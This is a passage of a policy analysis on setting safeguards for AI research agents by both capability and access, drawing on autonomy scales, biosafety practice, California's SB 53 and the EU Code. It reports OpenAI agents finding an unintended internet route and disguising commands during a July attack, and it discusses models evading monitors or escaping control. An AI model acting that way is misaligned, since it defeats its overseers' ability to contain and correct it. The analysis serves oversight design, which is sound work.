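| Access changes, and a model may gain more | Supports it, along with a minimum level of protection | Supports it only if access limits have almost no effect |
| Companies can relabel uses, and outsiders cannot easily check | Gives some support, but capability tests have similar problems | Gives some support, since one standard leaves fewer decisions to the company |
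| Strict rules slow safety research | Gives little support, because safeguards triggered by capability also cost time and compute | Counts against it, because low-access research would face the same rules |

The best argument for setting the strength of safeguards by capability alone is that there may be models no developer can reliably contain. If a model in a chat window could reach the training cluster about as easily as an agent with cluster credentials, their different permissions would matter very little, and the two deployments would need similar protection. The July attack makes this a realistic concern for models skilled at hacking. But the agents in that attack started with tools and a network connection, which a model that can only produce text in a chat window does not have.

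If access limits became that weak, a uniform standard should be strong enough for the research agents. None of the three companies' frameworks sets such a standard for AI research.

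## How could safeguards be scaled to autonomy and resources?

A company could set safeguards for each research agent based on both the model's capability and the agent's access. Published scales of agent autonomy mostly leave out compute, parallel copies and the power to change the next model's training or tests. A company would have to measure these itself, then check by experiment that an agent's real access matches the company's records.

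### What would a company have to measure?

Records can settle only part of each measurement.

| What to measure | What records can show | What needs judgement or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What each account may read, change or run | What the agent could do by combining several permissions |
| Network reach | Firewall rules and past traffic | Routes that nobody intended |
| Compute budget | Chip-hours used and the agent's limit | What the agent could do with that much compute |
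| Parallel agents | How many are running | Whether they can communicate and so act as one group |
| Time between human reviews | When somebody last approved or read the work | Whether that person understood it |
| Power over training data, evaluations and safeguards | Which accounts can edit the relevant files | Which files are relevant, and whether the agent can influence them through people |

Logs miss any open route that no agent has tried, and a list of permissions covers only the access that the company meant to grant. Neither would have revealed in advance the route to the internet that OpenAI's agents found in July.

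In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that cover several rows of this table. One is a "permission list", which records the actions AI systems may take and how much human approval, if any, each needs. They consider it one of the easier metrics for a company to start with. The company would still have to decide which actions to include, collect the permissions from every team and keep the list up to date.

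The time between reviews is harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. A timestamp shows that someone approved the work, but not whether they had that understanding or control. To find out whether reviews work, they suggest comparing the defects found in finished work that received different amounts of oversight. This takes more effort than their other suggestions for tracking oversight, and the comparison could mislead because companies presumably review their riskiest work most closely.

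A company should also record whether it can undo an action, because human approval does not make a deleted dataset easier to recover. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action itself that depends on how the tool works and what a rollback would require in practice.

### Published autonomy scales

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role left to the user:

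1. **Operator:** the user plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads and asks the user for advice.
4. **Approver:** the agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for an important action.
5. **Observer:** the agent works alone, and the user can only watch its logs or switch it off.

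Some researchers argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. For example, a company could require a very capable model to consult a person before every action. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes an older scale by Morris and colleagues that instead links higher autonomy to progress in general ability.

Feng and colleagues deliberately leave tools out of their five autonomy levels. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. It is highly autonomous but can do very little. An agent that can edit training code but asks for approval first would be at a lower level, yet it could do far more damage if the reviewer missed something.

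The scale's "user" can also be another AI. If one agent assigned work to a hundred others and approved their requests, each of the hundred could count as a level 4 agent even though no person had seen its work. A company that used the scale to set safeguards would need to count only human involvement.

Even human approval can become a formality, which Feng and colleagues call "rubber stamping". Suppose 30,000 agents, roughly the number that Anthropic had working at once in August 2026, each asked for one approval an hour. If each request took a person one minute, the company would need 500 people approving requests at every hour of the day. It would be tempted to approve requests faster or let agents ask less often.

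The three researchers suggest measuring autonomy by giving an agent a task without help, then adding human involvement until it succeeds. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5. This measures how much help the agent needs, but safeguards should depend on how much freedom the company gives it. An agent that needs no help might still have to get approval for every change.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses a broader scheme with four dimensions. It grades autonomy from A.0, where the system can act only as a person dictates, to A.5, where the system performs every task without oversight. The paper also grades the complexity of the agent's goals, the range of tasks it can do, and its "efficacy", or power to affect its surroundings.

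Efficacy is the closest of the four to access. It depends on how much the agent can change and on whether its environment is simulated, mediated by people, or physical. An agent with comprehensive control is rated E.3 in a simulated environment, E.4 in one mediated by people, and E.5 in a physical one.

A research agent on a company's cluster fits none of these environments well, because it acts directly on real systems but changes software instead of physical objects. The grade could also be wrong if the company is mistaken about the environment, as in Anthropic's misconfigured cyber tests.

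Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that they might need to add speed, scale and reversibility to their efficacy grades. They also point out that new tools or a new deployment can greatly change what the same model can do, and they see a case for regularly reassessing agents in each deployment.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) is the closest of these proposals to a rule for internal use. It sorts agents that an organisation builds for itself into risk tiers, adopts the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues, and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. That is a reasonable start, but a rule for research agents would need to combine an agent's level of autonomy with what it can change.

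### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research AI performs. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research institute, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the two levels below full autonomy are:

- **AL3:** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
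- **AL4:** AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above and no measured area was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3.

The index is a useful measure of how much the company relies on AI, and it describes real work instead of test scores. But it would be a poor trigger for safeguards on a particular agent because it does not measure access. Drawing a chart and rewriting a safety evaluation would both count as AL4 if Claude "led" the work.

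An average can also hide the most important changes. Suppose a company gives equal weight to 1,000 projects and lets AI lead one more of them, the evaluation it uses to approve new models. The index rises by only 0.1 percentage points. The company could avoid this by measuring each kind of work separately. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty tasks in AI research, each with an automation rating from 0 to 5. With a list like this, a company could require a review whenever AI began to lead its evaluation or safety work.

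Timing would be another problem. The index rose by about 25 points in six months, and Anthropic's Risk Reports can be up to six months apart. If Anthropic had set a trigger at 20%, the index could have gone from almost nothing to well past the trigger between two reports.

The ratings are also hard to verify. Anthropic used its own models to produce them from internal records such as Slack messages. A model might overrate or underrate AI's contribution, and the error could change when Anthropic replaced the rating model. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If crossing a limit required expensive safeguards, the company would also have a reason to rate a project AL3. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem by rating a random sample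 of projects.

Anthropic published two other sets of figures, on the oversight of its agents and the use of its compute, that are closer to what a trigger would need. Mint reports that a monitor checks every agent action before it happens, and that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. This figure doesn't show how many blocks were justified or how many harmful actions the monitor missed.

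If the billion decisions came from the same 30,000 or so agents, each made about 45 decisions an hour. At that rate, one agent would make about 360 decisions in the eight hours between human reviews, and a hundred agents would make about 36,000.

Anthropic also calculated that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work during one week in July, which required sorting its compute by purpose. A company that can do this can probably also track how much compute each group of agents uses, which it would need to do to enforce a compute limit.

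### The comparison with biosafety

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for work with infectious organisms. Laboratories choose their precautions based on the work being done as well as the organism. *Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the US biosafety manual, describes an assessment of the organism's hazardous characteristics, the activities that could expose people to it, the likelihood that exposure would cause an infection, and the probable consequences.

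For example, one technician might look at a sealed slide while another spins a large live culture in a centrifuge, which could release droplets if a tube broke. Both work with the same organism, but the second technician needs more protection.

Earlier editions of the World Health Organization (WHO) laboratory manual classified organisms by risk group and laboratories by biosafety level. In a draft of the fourth edition, WHO explains that this led to the "misconception" that an organism's risk group directly determines the laboratory's biosafety level. The actual risk also depends on the procedure and the competence of the staff.

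The equivalent for AI would be to assess the model, its access and the people who oversee it, since reviewers who can't follow an agent's work give a company little protection. A framework that sets safeguards by capability alone resembles the practice WHO was trying to correct.

The comparison with laboratory biosafety is limited because a laboratory worker decides which procedure to carry out, while an AI agent may choose its own steps and change them partway through a task. Some agents might also read the safety manual, recognise an inspection or look for a password that gets them past a restriction, none of which a virus can do. Precautions for an agent therefore have to work even though it may actively try to get around them.

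A company also cannot fully contain a research agent and still get the benefit, because the agent often has to change real code or use a real cluster to do its work. Scientists, by contrast, can learn a lot about a virus without letting it out of the laboratory.

AI companies also have less time to learn from experience. The biosafety manual's fifth edition is dated 2009 and its sixth 2020, according to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), and most of the organisms in it presumably changed little in between. An AI company may replace its best model several times a year, so it would have to reassess its agents far more often.

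### An illustrative table

The following scheme combines two capability tiers with three access tiers. It is an illustration, and all the limits in it are invented.

A model is in the lower capability tier if the company has good evidence that it is below the AI R&D threshold. It is in the higher tier if it has reached the threshold or the company cannot rule this out. The access tiers are:

- **Contained:** The agent has no internet connection and can change only its own working files. It may use up to 100 chip-hours a day and run as up to 10 parallel copies. A person checks its work before anyone uses it.
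- **Experimental:** The agent can run jobs on the research cluster, but it has no internet connection and cannot change training data, evaluations or safeguards that the company relies on. It may use up to 10,000 chip-hours a day, run as up to 500 copies and work for up to 24 hours between human reviews.
- **Critical:** The agent can change those training data, evaluations or safeguards, including its own permissions, or it exceeds any limit of the experimental tier.

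| Access | Lower capability | Higher capability |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | **Review:** monthly sample of logs. **Monitoring:** ordinary logging. **Approval:** team manager | **Review:** weekly sample of logs. **Monitoring:** live, with alerts. **Approval:** security team |
| Experimental | **Review:** daily check of results. **Monitoring:** automated, after each job. **Approval:** team manager and security team | **Review:** daily check, and a person approves large jobs. **Monitoring:** live, with power to stop a job. **Approval:** committee outside the research team |
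| Critical | **Review:** a person checks each important change before it takes effect. **Monitoring:** live, with alerts. **Approval:** committee outside the research team | **Review:** two people check each important change before it takes effect. **Monitoring:** live, and able to block an action. **Approval:** committee and an outside reviewer, based on a safety case |

The agent's highest measurement determines its access tier. If the tier depended on the average instead, a small compute budget would offset the power to rewrite an evaluation, even though rewriting one takes very little compute.

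The right-hand column sets minimum safeguards for capable models, in case they have more access than the company thinks. The bottom left cell covers models that are below the threshold but can still damage something important by accident. Google's rule for high-risk internal deployments does not cover this case.

Using three access tiers, instead of OpenAI's distinction between having tools and not having them, lets a company avoid paying for live monitoring when an agent can do little harm.

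The scheme depends on the access limits working. If a model regularly escaped the contained tier in tests, the company should treat every deployment of that model as critical.

### One agent moves through the table

Suppose a company builds an agent to look for better mixtures of training data. The company requires a new review whenever the agent moves to a higher tier of capability or access. It also requires one when any of the agent's resources, or the amount of its unreviewed work, has doubled since the last full review.

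| Change | Position afterwards | New review? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts in a sandbox with 40 chip-hours a day and 4 copies | Lower capability, contained | Yes, the initial review |
| Its compute rises to 70 chip-hours a day | The same | No |
| It gets permission to run jobs on the cluster, with 2,000 chip-hours a day and 50 copies reviewed every 8 hours | Lower capability, experimental | Yes, because of the new permission |
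| It grows to 70 copies reviewed every 12 hours | The same | Yes, because the amount of unreviewed work has doubled |
| It gets permission to edit the script that scores a safety evaluation, while its compute falls by half | Lower capability, critical | Yes, because of the new permission |
| The company replaces the model with a better one and cannot rule out that it has reached the threshold | Higher capability, critical | Yes, because of the new model |
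| The company takes away the permission to edit the script | Higher capability, experimental | No, once a test confirms that the agent can no longer edit it |
| A test finds an unintended route to the internet | Higher capability, critical | Yes, and the agent stops until the company closes the route |

The change to the scoring script matters more than any increase in compute, even though the agent has fewer resources afterwards. A rule based on compute alone would have relaxed the safeguards at that point.

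The new model needs a review even though nobody has changed its permissions. AISI missed this kind of change when it kept giving open internet access to increasingly capable models. As an extra precaution, the company could start each new model one access tier below its predecessor for a few weeks. This would extend the idea behind Anthropic's 14-day wait.

### Adding up small increases

Comparing each measurement with its value at the last full review prevents a company from missing a long series of small increases. But several measurements can also grow together. When the agent in the example went from 50 copies to 70, that was an increase of 40%. The time between reviews grew by 50%. Neither had doubled, but together they more than doubled the work that nobody had checked:

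*unreviewed agent-hours = parallel copies × hours between human reviews*

The total rose from 400 agent-hours (50 × 8) to 840 (70 × 12). At 45 decisions per agent-hour, the number of decisions between reviews rose from 18,000 to about 38,000. A new model that worked twice as fast would double that number again without changing the agent-hours, so a company with good logs should count decisions instead.

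The company would also need to count agents across teams, because otherwise a team could stay in the contained tier by splitting 40 copies into four groups of ten. The simplest rule is to treat agents as one group if they share a goal or can exchange messages. The company would need to test whether the groups were really separate, since OpenAI's agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another in July.

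### Who would approve a change of tier?

The team that wants more access for its agent should not decide alone, because it benefits if the agent works faster. In biology laboratories, the scientist in charge assesses the risk together with safety professionals and the institution's biosafety committee. Stony Brook University, summarising the sixth edition of the US biosafety manual, strongly recommends that these experts review the chosen safeguards, and notes that regulators or funders may require it. Laboratories should also check regularly whether the safeguards still suit the work.

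An AI company could set up a similar committee with security engineers, safety researchers and people from outside the research division. The committee would need the power to refuse requests, and its approvals should expire so that agents do not keep access they no longer use. If the chief executive could overrule the committee, as OpenAI's can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the company could be required to report each override to its board and an outside evaluator.

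Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as AISI or METR, make the decision. A developer would submit an agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The outside body would test the agent privately and issue a certificate for the tools and environment used in the tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, though renewal could be quicker if the change was minor.

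An outside body would decide more independently than the company, but it could hardly keep up with thousands of agents whose permissions change every day. It would be more practical for the outside body to approve the tier definitions and every agent in the highest tier, then check a random sample of the company's other decisions. Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Evaluators with that access could do these checks.

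### How would anyone test actual access?

A company needs to test whether an agent can get past its limits and whether anyone would notice. To test the limits, testers could use the agent's own account to try to reach the internet, contact another group of agents or change a harmless marker in a protected file. They should repeat these tests after every change to the network or permissions, and at random times in between. They should also have a highly capable model look for ways out, since a fixed checklist covers only the routes people have thought of.

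For detection, Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming". The company tells an AI system to sabotage experiments, insert hidden flaws or manipulate evaluation results in a copy of the company's research environment, then measures the percentage of these attempts that its normal oversight catches. The test does not establish how likely a model is to attempt these things without being told to. The copy may also differ from the real environment in ways that affect the result.

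Catching every attempt in a test is only limited evidence that safeguards are reliable. If the safeguards had a 1% chance of missing each attempt, a company would still catch 300 independent attempts in a row about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). So 300 successes are fairly good evidence that the safeguards miss fewer than 1% of such attempts, but they cannot support a much stronger claim.

The research fleet in the earlier worked example needed safeguards that missed no more than one harmful action in 50,000. To show this with the same confidence, the company would have to catch all of about 150,000 independent test attempts. The attempts would also have to resemble what a real agent might do, including tricks that the testers have not thought of. A company is unlikely to manage this, so it has more reason to reduce the number of agents that can change critical assets than to rely on catching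 almost every harmful action.

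## What do laws and codes require for internal use?

California law and the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* call for large developers to manage the risks of using their models internally. Neither specifies which safeguards a given level of access requires, so developers decide how much protection an internal research agent needs.

| | What it covers | Does it cover internal use? | Do autonomy or access change the duty? |
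|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Models whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Yes, through the developer's own framework and confidential summaries to the state | Not directly, though a lack of human oversight is part of how the law defines some risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which depends on having capabilities at the frontier | Yes, but the full assessment can wait until just before release | Developers must consider both, but must define their risk tiers by capability |

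### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute threshold. What a model can do or access does not affect whether the law applies.

The revenue test could miss a company that trains a frontier model, sells almost nothing and uses the model only for its own research. Such a company would still have to report serious incidents but would not have to write a safety framework.

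A large developer must publish, implement and comply with a framework. Two of the required topics concern internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law does not define "extensively", so it is unclear how much internal use counts, as with OpenAI's "large-scale".

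SB 53 therefore requires a developer to have an approach and follow it, but specifies little about what the approach must be. One company might promise a safety case before any agent can edit training code, while another might promise only that its security team will consider the risks. Both could meet the requirement, but California would have much more to enforce against the first. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

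Autonomy is part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The ways a model could cause this include carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and evading its developer's control. An agent that works overnight without review fits this definition more easily than a chatbot whose user approves every command, but the law does not require stronger safeguards as oversight decreases.

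The public may learn nothing about a model used only internally. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

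According to an analysis by the California Legislature, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of that revenue. The penalty applies to each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

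Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days and state whether it involved internal use. Most incidents count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts even without such harm, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why this could be hard to apply. Some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands, and the exemption for tests might not cover this because the test measured hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue that disguising commands on such a small scale did not materially raise the risk of catastrophe. California's lawsuit over the attack relies on other laws.

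SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations, or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or federal authorities. This protection is particularly important for internal use, which outsiders cannot observe.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency bills, like SB 53, and reports that Anthropic backed all three. Such laws can make a company disclose how it manages internal use, but disclosure alone does not limit what an agent may do. By June 2026, Amodei thought transparency was no longer enough.

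### The EU Code of Practice

The Code applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the EU's AI Act, systemic risk is specific to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act is binding, but signing the Code is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "use" to include use by the developer. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that assesses compliance. The report must describe the model's past and expected use, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", which clearly covers AI research.

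The weakness is that the full assessment and the report are due before a model goes on the market, not before staff start using it. Suppose a company first uses a model internally for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. During those months it must run lighter evaluations at trigger points it has chosen, and assess the model more thoroughly if the results call for it. If the results do not, the AI Office might not learn of the model's role in building its successor until much of that work was done.

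Signatories must consider affordances as well as capabilities and propensities when they look for risks. The Code's list of affordances includes access to tools, computing power and other AI systems, the ability to run many copies in parallel, and the "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes that developers have to examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities.

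But signatories must define the tiers they use to judge whether a risk is acceptable "in terms of model capabilities", though they may add other measures. For some risks they can use other criteria instead of tiers, but not for loss of control, which the Code requires every signatory to assess and which includes risks from AI that autonomously improves AI.

A developer must therefore study an agent's access, but does not have to include access in its tiers. The coding model described earlier could be in the same tier in the chat window and on the cluster, even after the company had identified the agent's credentials and overnight work as sources of risk. The company could still treat the two uses differently, because it must consider these findings when deciding what risk is acceptable, but it would decide how much difference the access made.

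The Code appears to allow a tier that combines capability with access, as Anthropic's sabotage threshold does, but not one based on access alone. A weaker model with permission to edit safety evaluations might therefore not reach any tier, even though it could do serious damage by accident.

The Code's security rules go further than some company policies. Signatories must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders. Anthropic, by contrast, excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard in 2025. This part of the Code covers theft, leaks and unauthorised access, but not sabotage by an agent with legitimate access.

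### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework, dated May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, while its Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires.

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
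| Models covered | Those that meet the legal definitions, including compute limits | Those that OpenAI judges could pose severe risks, whatever compute they used |
| Misaligned models | Three tiers for loss of control | Safeguards for large-scale internal use, triggered by High cybersecurity capability |

The compliance framework has a lower bar for harm, but it covers internal use less fully than release. OpenAI applies its risk process to the models it releases, but to internal use only "in some cases", which it does not specify, and only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general and gives circumvention as only one example. An internal agent that nobody was monitoring might be able to launch a destructive cyberattack without circumventing any oversight. OpenAI may well manage this risk elsewhere, but the compliance framework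 is the document that SB 53 requires it to follow.

The loss of control tiers are capability thresholds. At the second tier, a model has about the same impact as a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. At the third tier, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, can work alone for extended periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out an escape from human control. "Autonomy" here means how long the model could work alone, regardless of how long OpenAI allows it to. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks related to self-improvement.

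OpenAI says it tailors safeguards to a model's capability and deployment "as appropriate", but it doesn't list the controls required at each loss-of-control tier. The EU Code calls for at least a high-level description of the safeguards needed at each tier. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail, since it describes the public document as a summary for EU purposes.

One rule does cover changes in access. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI may have to update its report if a model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". Connecting an existing model to the training cluster could qualify, even if its test scores had not changed. The rule applies only once OpenAI has reason to believe its earlier judgment about acceptable risk no longer holds, so it does not require approval before the connection.

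### Is Anthropic's compliance framework binding on internal use?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In a post collected by the blogger thezvi, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of creating a weaker alternative to that policy, one with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments".

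Anthropic has legal duties concerning internal use, so the charge is wrong if it means the company has none. SB 53 requires Anthropic to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and to follow that description. The company must also send the state its summaries, whatever its framework contains.

Calvin could still be right that Anthropic has not committed to any specific limit. Anthropic's summary of the framework lists sabotage and loss of control among the risks the company assesses, along with tiers for evaluating model capabilities and protections for the weights. It mentions no condition that a model must meet before staff can use it. This omission is consistent with Calvin's charge, but a summary could easily leave such a condition out. Amodei replied publicly to Calvin and, according to thezvi's summary, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility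 is a reason to have few firm rules, so this defence does not show that the framework contains any.

The voluntary policy contains more specific promises than the compliance framework, including the 30-day deadline for publishing an analysis of a riskier internal model. If Anthropic missed that deadline, California could penalise it for breaking the compliance framework only if that framework contained the same promise. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. That prohibition could cover a company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it.

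Making frameworks enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less, since doing so reduces their legal risk. When Anthropic published its framework, it argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. That is true of commitments in the legal document, but a company can put its more ambitious ones elsewhere.

### Amodei's proposals for new laws

In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei called for giving the government the power to stop or discourage the release of models that could well cause a catastrophe. According to The Decoder, the accompanying proposal would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded company that kept its models in-house, while SB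 53's revenue test could miss it. Anthropic also wanted to move eventually from compute limits to capability thresholds, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time.

Amodei's essay of 30 November deals more directly with internal use. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, describes five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally.
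2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. A model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before contributing to research on future models.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

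The first two principles would fill the main gap in the current rules, because a company would have to do the assessment before its staff used the model and an outside authority could refuse permission. California receives only summaries of the company's own assessments, and the EU Code lets a company delay the full assessment until release.

If models arrive quickly, the waiting period could have a large effect on how much of the time a company can use its newest model for capabilities research. Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. With Anthropic's current 14-day wait, the newest model would be available for this research for 76 days, about 84% of the time. A 60-day wait would reduce this to a third. With a 90-day wait, each model would become available only when its successor was ready, so the company would always be doing this research with a model one generation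 old.

None of the five principles, as Mathur reports them, requires stronger safeguards when an agent receives more permissions. In September, Amodei said the embedded evaluators would check training pipelines and processes as well as finished models, down to the "nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They could therefore still help by comparing an agent's actual access with the company's description of it.

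### Responses to the proposals

Some critics want to go further than Amodei proposes. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

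Others support much of the outline but doubt that it would be enforceable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without being candid. He points to Anthropic's separate compliance framework as a sign that even a relatively careful company will write one document for the law and another "for real". He supports independent audits but asks who would choose the auditors and decide whether a report was good enough. He also thinks companies already give embedded evaluators less access than employees have, to protect their intellectual property. This could be a serious problem for checks on internal use, because AI research agents often work on the code and training methods that a company most wants to keep secret.

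Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also expects rules written for companies with large legal teams to protect those companies from new competitors. The first objection has some force, because a regulator that could extend the waiting period or block internal training would have power over research that the public cannot see. A law would need clear grounds for such decisions and a way to appeal them. The second objection applies better to audits and paperwork than to the waiting period, which would hurt the company with the best model most.

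People also disagree about how far a federal law should override state laws. Calvin criticised an earlier draft bill, which Anthropic had shared with Congress, because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. In November he wrote that a federal law should be "primarily a floor", with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability for harm. This matters for internal use because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal law that replaced it without covering internal deployment would remove the duties California has already imposed.
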